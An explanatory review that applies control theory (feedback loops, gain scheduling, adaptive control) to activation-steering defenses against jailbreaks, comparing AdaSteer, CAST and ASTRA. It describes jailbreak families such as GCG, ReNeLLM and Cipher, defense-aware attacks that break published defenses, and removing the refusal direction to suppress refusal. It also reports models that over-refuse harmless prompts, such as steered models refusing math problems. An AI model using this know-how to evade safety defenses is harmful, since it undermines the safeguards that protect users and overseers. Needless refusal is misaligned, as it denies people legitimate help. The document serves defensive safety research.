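# Stability and Failure Modes of Input-Dependent Activation Steering as a Safety Defense

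## Activation steering and feedback control in brief

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior as it runs by altering its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between prompt and answer. The trained weights stay the same. Researchers use steering to make text less toxic, to change its style and, as a safety defense, to make a model refuse harmful requests. The defense is mostly aimed at jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model answer requests it was trained to refuse.

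The simplest steering defenses make the same change to the activations on every prompt. Input-dependent steering measures the activations first, and the measurement determines the change's strength, its direction, or whether it happens at all. This makes it a controller in the engineering sense, and engineers have about a century of theory on when controllers settle, when they oscillate, and what happens if the real system differs from the one they designed for. The question is how much of that theory applies to steering defenses, and whether published measurements support its predictions about stability, model behavior the designer left out, and inputs chosen by an attacker.

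### What steering changes inside a model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its answer one token at a time. Inside the model each token becomes a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, often a few dozen, and each layer adds to it twice: once from an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and once from a small neural network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP). If x(k) is a token's list on entry to layer k, then

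x(k+1) = x(k) + attention output + MLP output

This running total is the residual stream. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) counts 2l + 1 contributions to the stream at the input of layer l (numbering from zero), made up of the token's initial embedding and two contributions from each earlier layer. An edit at the input of layer 12 therefore acts on the combined output of 25 components. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

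Steering toward refusal requires a direction in activation space that corresponds to refusing. The usual recipe, difference-in-means, is short. Run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, record the activations h at the same layer and token position, average each set, and subtract:

v = (mean of h over harmful prompts) − (mean of h over harmless prompts)

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) applied this method to refusal. The vector v points from one average to the other, and its length is the distance between them. Each combination of layer and token position after the instruction gives a different candidate vector, so the researchers tested them all. They looked for one that produced refusal when they added it, suppressed refusal when they removed its component from the activations, and otherwise changed the model's behavior as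 little as possible.

Applying the vector takes one addition. In the notation of Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, a defense that sets the strength separately for each prompt, the steered activation is

h′ = h + λv

where λ is the steering strength. (Many papers write α instead.) With the harmful-minus-harmless vector, a positive λ pushes toward refusal and a negative one toward compliance. In the common setup, which *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) also follows, the addition happens at every token, including each one the model generates.

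### Why one fixed strength is a poor defense

Jailbreaks differ in how much steering it takes to stop them. Zhao and colleagues tested Jailbreak Antidote, an earlier defense with a fixed steering coefficient, on the model Qwen2.5-7B. It stopped 100% of attacks made with GCG, which appends a machine-optimized string to the request. It stopped only 3% of attacks made with ReNeLLM, which disguises the request as a chore such as tidying a table or some code, and the model stopped the same share with no defense.

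Raising the steering strength λ is the obvious remedy, but it can severely damage the model's performance. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) steered a version of Llama-3.1-8B that they had fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests, and tested it on 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Accuracy was 35.5% without steering, 16.5% at a strength of 5 and zero at 10. In Gemma-2-9B, a strength of 20 left accuracy roughly stable but lowered the attack success rate by only 4.6 to 18.8 percentage points, depending on how they had trained the model and which layers they steered. Some of the difference between the models may come from the size of their activations, but whatever the cause, a strength tuned on one model is a poor guide to the right strength for another.

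Steering can also make a model refuse harmless prompts. AdaSteer includes a second vector that offsets the push toward refusal on these prompts. When Zhao and colleagues removed it, Llama-3.1's rate of compliance with harmless but alarming-sounding requests fell from 97.8% to 74.35%, while its resistance to jailbreaks hardly changed. *BarrierSteer* (2026), which steers activations toward a learned safe region, notes that a stronger correction generally improves robustness to jailbreaks but can increase needless refusals or make the model less useful. Conversely, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026), steering meant to reduce needless refusals cut the jailbreak robustness of Llama-8B-Instruct by 35% to 55%.

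A designer can still search for the best compromise, and sometimes there is a clear one. *SafeSteer* (2025), working with a model that takes images as well as text, found the fewest successful attacks and the highest utility at the same initial strength, 1.0, with worse results on either side. But that is an optimum on average, and individual prompts can still fall through. *Noise Out, Bias In* (2026) gives a simple condition for when they must. Let p be the quantity that steering is supposed to raise, and suppose it responds linearly:

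p(t) = a·p(t−1) + b·λ + d

Here a (between 0 and 1) is the share of p that persists from one step to the next, b is the sensitivity to steering, and d is the drift toward the unsteered answer. Under a constant λ, p settles at (bλ + d)/(1 − a). It therefore reaches a target s only if

λ ≥ ((1 − a)s − d)/b

Because a, b and d vary between examples, each example has its own threshold. If the highest threshold exceeds the highest strength at which the model still writes coherent text, no constant λ works for every example. The derivation comes from work on diffusion language models, which refine text over repeated passes, where the goal was to bias answers rather than to build a defense. The algebra requires only a linear response, though that is itself an approximation.

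### The control loop

A room with a thermostat has all the parts of a control loop. The room and its heating and cooling unit are the plant, the system under control. The temperature is the state, and a thermometer is the sensor. The controller compares the reading with a setpoint, say 20 °C, and turns the difference, called the error, into heating or cooling. The gain is how much heating or cooling it applies per degree of error. Cold air from an open window is a disturbance. A heater on a timer is open-loop control because it runs from six to eight regardless of the temperature. The thermostat is closed-loop because its next reading includes the effect of its last action.

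Closing the loop makes correction possible, and it also makes instability possible. Suppose that every ten minutes the unit removes a fraction K of the error e while the window adds w degrees back:

e(k+1) = (1 − K)·e(k) + w

The room starts 8 degrees too cold, with w = 1. At K = 0.5 the error goes 8, 5, 3.5, 2.75 and settles at 2. It never reaches zero, because at zero error the controller would do nothing and the window would still be open. The remaining error is called the steady-state error, and here it equals w/K. Raising K to 1.5 shrinks it to about 0.67, but the room now overshoots, with errors of 8, −3, 2.5 and −0.25. At K = 2.2 the errors are 8, −8.6, 11.3 and −12.6, and they keep growing in size. The loop is unstable even though the thermometer is accurate and every correction is in the right direction.

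The rule in this example is proportional control. A PID controller adds an integral term, which sums past errors and can remove the steady-state error. It also adds a derivative term, which responds to how fast the error is changing and damps the overshoot.

With a disturbance that never stops, the most one can usually ask is that bounded disturbances produce bounded errors. Input-to-state stability makes this exact. A system has the property if, for every starting error e(0) and every bounded disturbance w,

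‖e(k)‖ ≤ β(‖e(0)‖, k) + γ(sup ‖w‖)

The bars measure size, and sup ‖w‖ is the largest size the disturbance ever reaches. The function β grows with the starting error and fades to zero as the steps go by. The function γ is zero when there is no disturbance and increases with it. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, derive a linear case for steering:

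‖e(k)‖ ≤ qᵏ·‖e(0)‖ + sup ‖w‖/(1 − q), with q < 1

For the thermostat, q is |1 − K|. The inequality bounds the error, but the bound can be high. If q is 0.9, the bound approaches ten times the largest disturbance, which may be far more than a model can tolerate and still refuse.

These terms map onto a steered model as follows.

| Control term | Thermostat | Steered language model |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | Room with its heating and cooling unit | The model's own computation |
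| State | Temperature | Activations in the residual stream |
| Sensor | Thermometer | Projection of the activations onto a direction, or a small trained classifier (a probe) |
| Setpoint | 20 °C | Target reading, such as the average for prompts the model refuses |
| Controller | Rule from error to heat | Rule from reading to steering strength, direction or on/off state |
| Gain | Heat per degree of error | Change in the correction per unit of change in the reading |
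| Control input | Heat | The added vector λv |
| Disturbance | Open window | Anything else that moves the activations, including an attacker's wording |
| Open loop | Timer | A fixed instruction in the prompt, or the same λv on every input |
| Closed loop | Thermostat | Steering whose later readings include the effect of earlier corrections |

Most of this mapping follows *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026), a survey that treats prompting as open-loop control and activation steering as state feedback. The second label doesn't fit the fixed formula, since λv is the same for every h. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues show that several standard steering methods have the form of a proportional controller, with the difference-in-means vector as the error. But that error is an average over training prompts, computed in advance, so the correction is still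 open-loop for any given prompt. A defense that reads the prompt only once, to set λ, is between open-loop and feedback control, because its correction depends on a measurement but it doesn't check whether the correction worked. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies full feedback control to robot models, with a controller that keeps adjusting the activations of individual neurons while the robot carries out its task.

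### Three clocks

The thermostat has only one kind of time step, but a language model has three, so a claim about stability means little unless it is clear which kind k indexes.

When feedback runs from **layer to layer**, each time step is one layer in the processing of a single token. A correction at layer 10 changes what layer 11 receives. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues use this kind of time step. The process ends at the last layer, which may be too few steps for a guarantee about the eventual error to take effect.

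In token-to-token control, each step is one generated token. That token joins the text the model conditions on, so a correction now affects later readings. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) presents a controller that works at this timescale. It measures how far each token's activations fall short of the target behavior, keeps a running average of the shortfall, and steers with higher probability while the answer lags behind the target. The paper warns that such loops "can oscillate or drift". Steering every token equally, the alternative, erodes fluency. On one model, *SafeSteer* got its best results by steering only the first 30 tokens; steering for longer added little safety and did more damage on harmless tasks.

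At the turn-to-turn timescale, one step is one exchange between user and model. *DIAL* (2026) tested whether a steered concept survives a ten-turn conversation when steering acts on every token at constant strength. The concept score fell from 1.13 at turn 2 to 0.69 at turn 10, compared with 0.16 without steering. The concepts came from a general steering benchmark, so the size of the drop may differ for refusal. Attackers also work across turns. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) notes that safety-relevant context is spread across turns, so a check that scores each message alone can miss it.

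Stability across layers does not imply stability across generated tokens. A correction can converge across the layers for every token and still leave a small error each time, and those errors carry into the text from which the model generates later tokens.

### How researchers score a defense

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that produce the forbidden behavior. Papers differ on what counts as success. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem had a second model, LlamaGuard-3-8B, judge the answers, while *What Drives Representation Steering?* counts any completion that gets past refusal. Zhao and colleagues report the complement, a defense success rate. Because the measures differ, small differences between papers' results mean little.

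Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests. Tests for it use prompts that only sound dangerous, such as a question about killing time at an airport. Over-refusal should be considered alongside attack success rate, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. For one of the Gemma-2-9B versions that Nguyen, Dras and Naseem trained, no attack succeeded on one set of harmful prompts, but the model also refused 31.6% of the harmless prompts.

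The attack success rate also depends on what the attacker can see. A static attack is text prepared without regard to the defense. In a defense-aware attack, the attacker optimizes against the defended model, for example by trying a prompt, observing the result and revising. Papers usually call this an "adaptive attack", which can be confusing here because in control engineering an adaptive controller updates its own parameters as it runs.

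Defense-aware attacks can succeed far more often than static ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) measured the difference for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads while doing a task. On Qwen3-4B, the success rate of the strongest attack, averaged over the defenses, was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for defense-aware ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) broke 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of them with an attack success rate above 90%, although most had originally reported rates near zero.

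Attackers also succeed more often when they can make more queries. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% at the largest query budget tested.

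## How input-dependent defenses set the correction for each prompt

How much control theory applies to an input-dependent defense depends on the shape of the rule that turns its measurement into a correction, and on whether a correction can affect later measurements. This section starts with AdaSteer because Zhao and colleagues published both its rule and its fitted constants.

### AdaSteer's two readings

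AdaSteer measures each prompt along two directions. For the rejection direction, Zhao and colleagues used only harmful prompts, some that the model refused and some that it answered. The direction is a difference-in-means vector, taken at the last token of each prompt:

d_R = (mean over refused harmful prompts) − (mean over answered harmful prompts)

Both groups are harmful, so the difference should reflect refusing and not harmfulness. For the harmfulness direction they used only prompts that the model answered:

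d_H = (mean over answered harmless prompts) − (mean over answered harmful prompts)

Despite its name, this vector points from harmful toward harmless.

The average for answered harmful prompts, μ, appears in both formulas and serves as the origin. A new prompt with activation h has the position

pos = (h − μ)·d

along either direction, where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Jailbreaks with a more negative position on the rejection direction needed more steering before the model refused, and the relation was almost a straight line. To fit it, the researchers took harmful prompts that the model answered, steered at various strengths and noted the strength that produced a refusal. They fitted a second line to harmless prompts that the model wrongly refused, noting how much steering it took to get an answer. This gave two rules:

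λ_r = w_r·pos_R + b_r

λ_c = w_c·pos_H + b_c

(They call the fit logistic regression, but both rules are linear.) On LLaMA-3.1, w_r is negative and w_c positive. A prompt far from refusal gets a stronger push to refuse, and a prompt that looks harmless gets a stronger push to comply. The update adds both:

h′ = h + λ_r·v_R + λ_c·v_H

AdaSteer applies its correction at every layer and every token. The vector v_R is d_R, while v_H is the projection of d_H onto d_R, with its sign reversed if it fails to make the model more compliant. A projection onto d_R is a multiple of d_R, so at any given layer the two vectors lie on the same line. AdaSteer therefore takes two measurements of each prompt but can only move the activations forward or backward along one direction. An experiment in the paper is consistent with this. When the researchers replaced v_H with a reversed v_R on LLaMA-3.1, the defense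 success rate barely changed, from 91.86% to 92.14%, though the model answered slightly fewer harmless prompts.

An example with invented numbers shows why the second reading is necessary. Suppose activations have two entries instead of LLaMA-3.1's 4,096, and their averages are (1, 1) for answered harmful prompts, (3, 1) for refused harmful prompts and (0, 3) for answered harmless prompts. Then d_R = (2, 0) and d_H = (−1, 2). The paper's projection formula, d_R(d_R·d_H), gives v_H = (−4, 0), which points away from refusal. Suppose also that the fitted rules are λ_r = −0.25·pos_R + 0.5 and λ_c = 0.125·pos_H.

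Suppose a jailbreak prompt has the activation h = (−1, 0). Subtracting μ leaves (−2, −1), so pos_R = −4 and pos_H = 0. The strengths are λ_r = 1.5 and λ_c = 0, and the steered activation is (−1, 0) + 1.5·(2, 0) = (2, 0), most of the way to the refused prompts' first coordinate of 3. A harmless prompt at (−1, 3) also has pos_R = −4, so the rejection term alone would shift it by the same amount. But its pos_H is 6, which makes λ_c = 0.75, and the second term, 0.75·(−4, 0), cancels the first and leaves the activation unchanged.

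Zhao and colleagues clip both λ values because extreme strengths can make the model produce broken text. For LLaMA-3.1 the published rule is λ_r = −0.02·pos_R − 1.2, clipped to stay between 0.08 and 0.22, so λ_r changes linearly only for positions from −71 to −64. The average positions of the test sets run from about −75 for one jailbreak method to −26 for another, so over most of that span λ_r is at one of its two limits. Even harmless prompts get a push of at least 0.08 toward refusal, which λ_c then has to offset. The published constants are only approximate, since one set of harmless prompts has a reported average λ_c of 0.32, above the stated upper limit of 0.25.

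### Whether AdaSteer has any feedback

AdaSteer computes each strength from one layer, which on LLaMA-3.1 is layer 8 for λ_r and layer 13 for λ_c. It then applies both strengths at all layers. Because this includes the layers below layer 8, it must compute the strengths before steering starts, from unsteered activations. The paper describes no second measurement, either at later layers or while the model writes its answer.

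That makes AdaSteer a feedforward rule. It can't oscillate within one answer the way an overcorrecting thermostat does, because none of its readings include the effect of a correction. But if a prompt's position gives a λ that is too low, λ stays too low for the whole answer.

### What the AdaSteer tests found

Zhao and colleagues tested three models against seven kinds of jailbreak, including GCG, ReNeLLM, AIM (a role-play prompt that tells the model to ignore ethics), Cipher (which hides the request in an encoding) and Multilingual (which translates the request into languages with little training data). GPT-4o judged whether each answer refused the request. They also measured how often the models answered harmless requests that sound alarming. On ordinary instructions, they measured how often a judge preferred the steered model's answers over the original model's, where a win rate of 50%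 means no difference.

| Model | Defense success, before → after | Harmless requests answered, before → after | Win rate with AdaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38.14% → 91.86% | 94.40% → 97.85% | 50.01% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.43% → 91.71% | 95.00% → 91.10% | 48.36% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.29% → 85.86% | 86.25% → 92.80% | 48.28% |

(The seven individual baseline scores printed for LLaMA-3.1 average 44.57%, so either one of them or the 38.14% is probably a misprint. The improvement is large either way.)

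AdaSteer made the biggest difference against Cipher attacks. The three models resisted none of these attacks without a defense, and 75% to 88% with AdaSteer. Gemma-2's resistance to GCG attacks fell slightly, from 90% to 86%. AdaSteer also raised defense success on a smaller and a larger version of Qwen2.5, to 80.29% at 3 billion parameters and 93.71% at 14 billion.

Qwen2.5-7B is the only model in the table that became more likely to refuse harmless requests, apparently because its readings don't separate them well from jailbreaks. On the rejection direction, ReNeLLM jailbreaks have an average position of 123.3 and one set of harmless requests has 122.0, so the harmless set gets a slightly stronger push to refuse (0.16 against 0.15). The harmfulness reading doesn't separate the groups cleanly either. Zhao and colleagues credit further tuning on their validation set for the good results on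 this model, which means that the tuned constants are compensating for the poor separation. Those constants might not work for a new kind of prompt.

AdaSteer's validation set had only four jailbreak prompts: Dev Mode V2, Dev Mode + Ranti, BetterDAN and Evil Confidant. All four were among the five most upvoted on a jailbreak-sharing site. The researchers kept the fifth, AIM, for the test, so it is a weaker check on generalization than Cipher or Multilingual. They found the steering directions from only 15 answered harmful prompts for LLaMA-3.1, 13 for Qwen2.5 and 5 for Gemma-2, plus equal numbers of the other two kinds of prompt. All seven test attacks were static, and there have since been reports of AdaSteer failing.

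### CAST and the gate

Conditional activation steering (CAST), which Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced, uses the reading only to decide whether to steer. The strength is always the same. Its rule is

h′ = h + f(s)·λ·v

where f(s) is 1 if the reading s is above a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. The reading is the cosine similarity between h and its projection onto a condition vector c. A little algebra turns this into

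s = |h·c| / (‖h‖·‖c‖)

which is how closely h lines up with c, ignoring whether it points along c or directly away from it. (The released version also passes the projection through a squashing function.)

To make c, Lee and colleagues generated 4,050 harmful prompts, paired each with a harmless instruction, and used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the activations varied most. They then searched for the combination of layer, threshold, and side of the threshold counted as harmful that gave the best F1 score, which penalizes both missed harmful prompts and false alarms. The settings vary a lot between models. On Hermes 2 Pro, a fine-tuned Llama 3, the gate opens when s at layer 7 is below 0.048, whereas on Qwen 1.5 1.8B it opens when s at layer 8 is above 0.031. *PatchBench* (2026), which uses CAST as a baseline, searches for the threshold in steps of 0.001.

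The gate worked as intended, keeping most of the refusals that steering added on harmful prompts and preventing nearly all of those it added on harmless ones. Without steering, Hermes 2 Pro refused 19.33% of harmful prompts and 1.00% of harmless ones. Steering every prompt raised those rates to 98.00% and 91.80%, which made the model nearly useless. With the gate, they were 83.33% and 2.40%. The other six models showed much the same pattern.

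These were plain harmful requests, though. When Zhao and colleagues ran CAST against their seven jailbreaks, average defense success was 63.43% on LLaMA-3.1, 42.00% on Qwen2.5 and 34.14% on Gemma-2. The last two are within four points of the scores with no defense. They argue that the gate separates ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones, but jailbreaks are made to resemble harmless ones. This explanation is plausible, although CAST was a competing baseline in their study, so another team might have tuned it better.

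Gates also open when they shouldn't. *AlphaSteer* (2025) reports 0% accuracy for CAST on two sets of math problems, on every model tested. On Llama-3.1-8B, the readings for math problems fell mostly on the harmful side of the threshold, so the model refused to solve them. The harmless examples in CAST's standard setup are everyday instructions, which may be why the threshold search didn't account for math. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), which used CAST to reduce toxic text, the gate often stayed closed. On Gemma 2 2B, CAST did little to reduce toxicity but didn't damage the model's abilities. With a fixed threshold, a small error in the reading can cause a full-strength correction on a harmless prompt or no correction on a harmful one.

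CAST checks the condition only while the model processes the prompt, and if the gate opens, it stays open for the whole answer. The reimplementation in *C-ΔΘ* (2026) does the same. In every harmfulness gate that Lee and colleagues list, the layer where CAST checks the condition comes before the layers where it applies the correction. The correction therefore can't affect the check even during the first pass, so CAST has no feedback within an answer either.

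Later designs replace the single switch with finer control. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* varies the strength of the correction. *GAPS* (2026) adds two gates for each entry of the activation. One depends on whether that entry carries information about the behavior, and the other on whether it needs correcting now. With both gates fully open, the method reduces to CAST or to dynamic scaling. *AlphaSteer* learns a map from activation to correction, constrained so that the correction is close to zero on harmless inputs. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes two more variants. One builds a new steering vector from each input. The other rotates the activation instead of adding to it, but only when the activation already points toward the target feature.

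### A projection rule for vision-language models

An attacker can also jailbreak a model that reads both images and text by making small changes to an image's pixels. *Steering Away from Harm* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2024) introduces ASTRA, a defense against such attacks. ASTRA subtracts a harmful direction from the current activation in proportion to how strongly the activation points that way.

To find the direction, the researchers made 16 adversarial images by adjusting pixels step by step until the model was likely to comply with harmful requests. A vision-language model divides an image into visual tokens, and only some of them cause the jailbreak. So the researchers hid random sets of tokens 96 times per image, recorded how likely the model was to begin its answer with "Sure", and fitted a linear model to estimate each token's influence. The steering vector v is the average difference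 between the activation for the full image and the activation with the 15 most influential tokens hidden.

Without calibration, the rule would read the cosine of the angle between h and v, and correct only if it is positive. Activations tend to cluster far from the origin, however, and seen from the origin, points in a distant cluster all lie in nearly the same direction. The angle then says little about whether an input is harmful. Wang and colleagues therefore measure from a calibration point h₀ near the middle of the cluster, averaged from the model's answers to "What is the image about?" for 21 ordinary photographs. With c for the cosine of the angle between h − h₀ and v, and K for the gain, the calibrated rule is

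h′ = h − K·max(c, 0)·‖h‖·v/‖v‖

An activation on the harmless side of h₀ gets no correction. On the other side, the correction grows with the cosine and with the size of h.

On Qwen2-VL, with the smallest image changes tested, the attack success rate was 67.27% with no defense, 50.00% with the uncalibrated rule, and 6.06% after adding the calibration point h₀. Scores on two vision benchmarks moved by about two points at most on the three models tested, and the models answered harmless but alarming prompts as often as before. But those attack images were static. When Wang and colleagues generated new ones with full knowledge of v, h₀ and K, attacks of the same size succeeded 58.16% of the time on Qwen2-VL. On MiniGPT-4, the rate rose only from 9.09% to 13.64%.

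The gain ranged from 5 to 15. If h₀ were zero, a gain of 1 would remove exactly the part of h that points along v. A gain of 7 would subtract seven times that part, leaving a component six times as large in the opposite direction. In the previous section's thermostat example, a gain above 2 made the errors grow without limit. That can't happen here within a single token, because the rule acts at only one layer and gives no correction when the reading is negative. But gains of 5 to 15 make the rule sensitive to small errors in c, especially near h₀, where a slight movement of the activation can change the angle completely. Wang and colleagues don't report how close activations come to h₀.

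This rule leaves the prompt's tokens alone but, unlike AdaSteer and CAST, takes a new reading at every token the model generates. That creates a narrow feedback loop. A correction at layer 14 changes only the layers above it, so it can affect layer 14's next reading only by changing which token the model picks.

### The shape of each rule

The table below gives the correction that three published rules produce at different readings. The CAST column is for Hermes 2 Pro, where a low reading means harmful. The AdaSteer column gives λ_r on LLaMA-3.1, calculated from the published constants. For the projection rule, on Qwen2-VL with a gain of 7, the table gives the correction as a multiple of the activation's size.

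| CAST reading s | Strength | AdaSteer reading pos_R | λ_r | Projection reading c | Correction ÷ ‖h‖ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 1.7 | −80 | 0.22 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 0.040 | 1.7 | −71 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.047 | 1.7 | −69 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 0.049 | 0 | −66 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 0.100 | 0 | −50 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 1.40 |

CAST uses on/off control, applying either its full correction or none. AdaSteer's correction is proportional to the reading over a short range and saturates outside it, staying at a limit even if the reading changes further. The projection rule applies a proportional correction only when the reading is on one side of zero. Because a cosine can't exceed 1, this correction has a maximum, but at a gain of 7 the maximum is seven times the size of the activation, far too high to prevent an excessive correction. Other designs act mainly at a boundary. Activation capping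 keeps a reading within set limits, and *BarrierSteer* corrects an activation to keep it inside the learned safe region.

| Defense | Shape of the rule | When it reads | Where it adds the correction | Feedback within an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed steering | Constant | Never | Chosen layers, every token | None |
| CAST (Lee and colleagues) | On/off | Once, on the prompt | Layers after the sensor, every token | None |
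| AdaSteer (Zhao and colleagues) | Proportional, then saturating | Once, on the prompt | All layers, every token | None |
| ASTRA (Wang and colleagues) | Off below zero, proportional above | At each generated token | One layer, generated tokens only | Yes, through the choice of words |

Even defenses that take only one reading per prompt can form a feedback loop over a conversation. When the user sends a second message, the prompt usually includes the model's first answer, which the defense may have steered. If CAST or AdaSteer takes a new reading then, it measures text that its own earlier correction helped produce. A refusal in the first turn could move the second reading toward or away from the threshold. The published tests of both defenses used single prompts, so they give no evidence of which way it moves.

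## Gain scheduling and adaptive control: which theory applies

Papers on steering call many different rules "adaptive". AdaSteer is named as an adaptive method, but Zhao and colleagues fitted its constants before deployment and they stay fixed afterwards. The best-known proofs and failures in adaptive control concern parameters that change while the controller runs. A rule with fixed constants belongs under gain scheduling, which has a different theory and conditions.

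### What makes a controller adaptive

*Adaptive Control* (Landau, Lozano and colleagues, 2011) defines an adaptive system as one with a second loop on top of ordinary feedback. The second loop measures how well the first is working, for example how quickly its oscillations die out, compares this with a target, and adjusts the controller's parameters to reduce the difference. A fixed controller that tolerates changes in the plant isn't adaptive by this definition, because nothing measures its performance.

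The second loop can only search among the controller's available settings. Landau and colleagues therefore assume that for every plant the controller might be used on, some setting gives the required performance. If no steering strength makes a model both refuse a request and write coherent text, adaptation won't find one.

*A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces adaptive control to 1950s autopilots, which had to work over a wide range of flight conditions. The MIT rule of 1958, an early method for updating a controller's parameters, moved each parameter in the direction that reduced the squared error. It could make the loop unstable, especially when the adjustment lagged behind the error. Engineers replaced it with update methods they could prove stable.

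### The simplest adaptive controller

Take the thermostat again, but suppose that the engineer doesn't know how fast the room loses heat or how strong the heater is. Let x be the room's temperature above the outdoor temperature, and u the heat supplied. The plant is

dx/dt = a·x + b·u

The engineer doesn't know a or b, except that b is positive because heat warms the room. The next step is to write down how the room ought to respond to the dial setting r:

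dx_m/dt = −a_m·x_m + b_m·r, with a_m > 0

This is the reference model, which the controller computes alongside the real room. The controller sets u = k₁·x + k₂·r. The tracking error is e = x − x_m, and each parameter changes in proportion to the error times the signal that the parameter multiplies:

dk₁/dt = −g·e·x

dk₂/dt = −g·e·r

The constant g sets how fast the controller adapts. If the room is warmer than the model and x is positive, k₁ falls and the controller supplies less heat. If b were negative, both updates would need the opposite sign, so the engineer must know the sign of b.

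The stability proof takes a few lines. (It is a special case of a theorem that Gibson, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2013) prove in *On Adaptive Control with Closed-loop Reference Models*.) With k₁* = −(a + a_m)/b and k₂* = b_m/b, the room would behave exactly like the reference model. Subtracting the model's equation from the plant's gives

de/dt = −a_m·e + b·[(k₁ − k₁*)·x + (k₂ − k₂*)·r]

Now combine the tracking error and the two parameter errors in one number:

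V = e²/2 + (b/2g)·[(k₁ − k₁*)² + (k₂ − k₂*)²]

When we differentiate V and substitute the update rules, every term that contains a parameter error cancels, leaving

dV/dt = −a_m·e²

V is a Lyapunov function, a measure of total error that never increases, so neither e nor the parameters can grow without limit. Since V can't fall below zero, the integral of e² over all time is at most V(0)/a_m. Every signal in the loop is bounded, so e can't change arbitrarily fast. Because the integral is also finite, e must shrink to zero.

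However, the parameters need not reach k₁* and k₂*. Suppose a, b, a_m and g are all 1 and the dial is at zero. The plant no longer models a room, because x grows if the controller does nothing. If x starts at 1 and x_m and k₁ start at 0, the equations keep x² + (1 + k₁)² constant at 2. So x rises to 1.41 and then falls to zero, while k₁ stops at −2.41 instead of the ideal −2. If something then pushes x back to 1, k₁ ends at −2.73. After ten such pushes, counting the initial x = 1 as the first, k₁ is at −4.32. It can never rise, because its rate of change is −x² when the dial is at zero. To drive the parameters to their ideal values, the dial setting must vary enough to reveal a and b separately, a condition known as persistent excitation.

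Those later pushes break the proof's assumptions, which allow an initial error but no later disturbances. The proof also assumes that the plant is first-order, that a and b stay constant, that the sensor measures x exactly, and that r is bounded. Gibson and colleagues note that disturbances or unmodeled dynamics call for a modified update. Proofs for more complicated plants have similar conditions. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) found that these proofs all required the designer to know a limit on the plant's complexity and, roughly, how directly its input acts on its output. They also built examples in which small violations of these conditions lead to instability.

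Rohrs and colleagues make another point that matters for a safety defense. Outside inputs can determine whether a loop with an adaptive controller is stable, because they affect the controller's parameters. They have no such effect when both the plant and the controller are linear and the controller is fixed.

### Gain scheduling

A gain scheduler also changes the controller's parameters, but it takes them from a fixed rule. An autopilot, for example, measures speed and altitude and applies the gains that engineers chose for those conditions. Landau and colleagues describe a scheduler for steel galvanizing that uses the speed of the steel strip and the position of an actuator. They call the method open-loop adaptive control because the system doesn't check whether the new gains improved performance.

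The rule has no memory, so the gains return to their earlier values whenever speed and altitude do, whatever happened in between. Ten disturbances can't make the gains drift from their starting values the way ten pushes made k₁ drift, though the gains may still be wrong.

Gain scheduling works if the scheduling variable captures the plant's nonlinearity, so that its value determines how the plant responds and therefore which gains are right. Landau and colleagues warn that the system can fail if this relationship changes. The variable should also change slowly. In *Gain Scheduling* (1992), Shamma and Athans trace this rule of thumb, "schedule on a slow variable", to basic properties of feedback.

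### Why stability at every setting isn't enough

Engineers usually design a schedule one setting at a time, treating the scheduling variable as frozen. A loop can be stable at every frozen setting and unstable when the setting moves. Suppose a system has two numbers, x and y, and two settings:

Setting A: new x = 2y, new y = 0

Setting B: new x = 0, new y = 2x

If the state starts at (1, 1), setting A takes it to (2, 0) and then (0, 0), while setting B takes it to (0, 2) and then (0, 0). Either setting by itself removes any error in two steps. But if the settings alternate, starting with A, the state goes to (2, 0), (0, 4), (8, 0), (0, 16), and keeps growing. Each setting doubles one number and erases the other, and each switch happens just before the doubled number would be erased. Holding each setting for two steps would bring the state to zero.

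This can't happen in the one-number thermostat loop, where every gain between 0 and 2 shrinks the error, so any sequence of such gains is also safe. It could happen in a language model, because its activations have thousands of entries.

Bernhardsson and Åström's lecture slides, also titled *Gain Scheduling*, present a more realistic case from Shamma and Athans. The plant is a lightly damped oscillator with stiffness 1 + 0.5θ, where the scheduling variable θ ranges from −1 to 1. The controller gives the same step response and good safety margins at every fixed value of θ. Yet the system becomes unstable when θ follows cos(2t). The stiffness then varies at twice the oscillator's natural frequency, which can feed energy into the motion, as a child pumps a swing by standing and crouching twice per cycle.

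Several theorems guarantee stability if the scheduling variable changes slowly enough. In *Survey of Gain-Scheduling Analysis & Design*, Leith and Leithead note that these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a system that violates them may still be stable. They also report that engineers often cite the theorems to justify a design but rarely calculate how slow the change must be. The analysis is harder when the scheduling variable is part of the plant's state, because the variable and the plant then affect each other.

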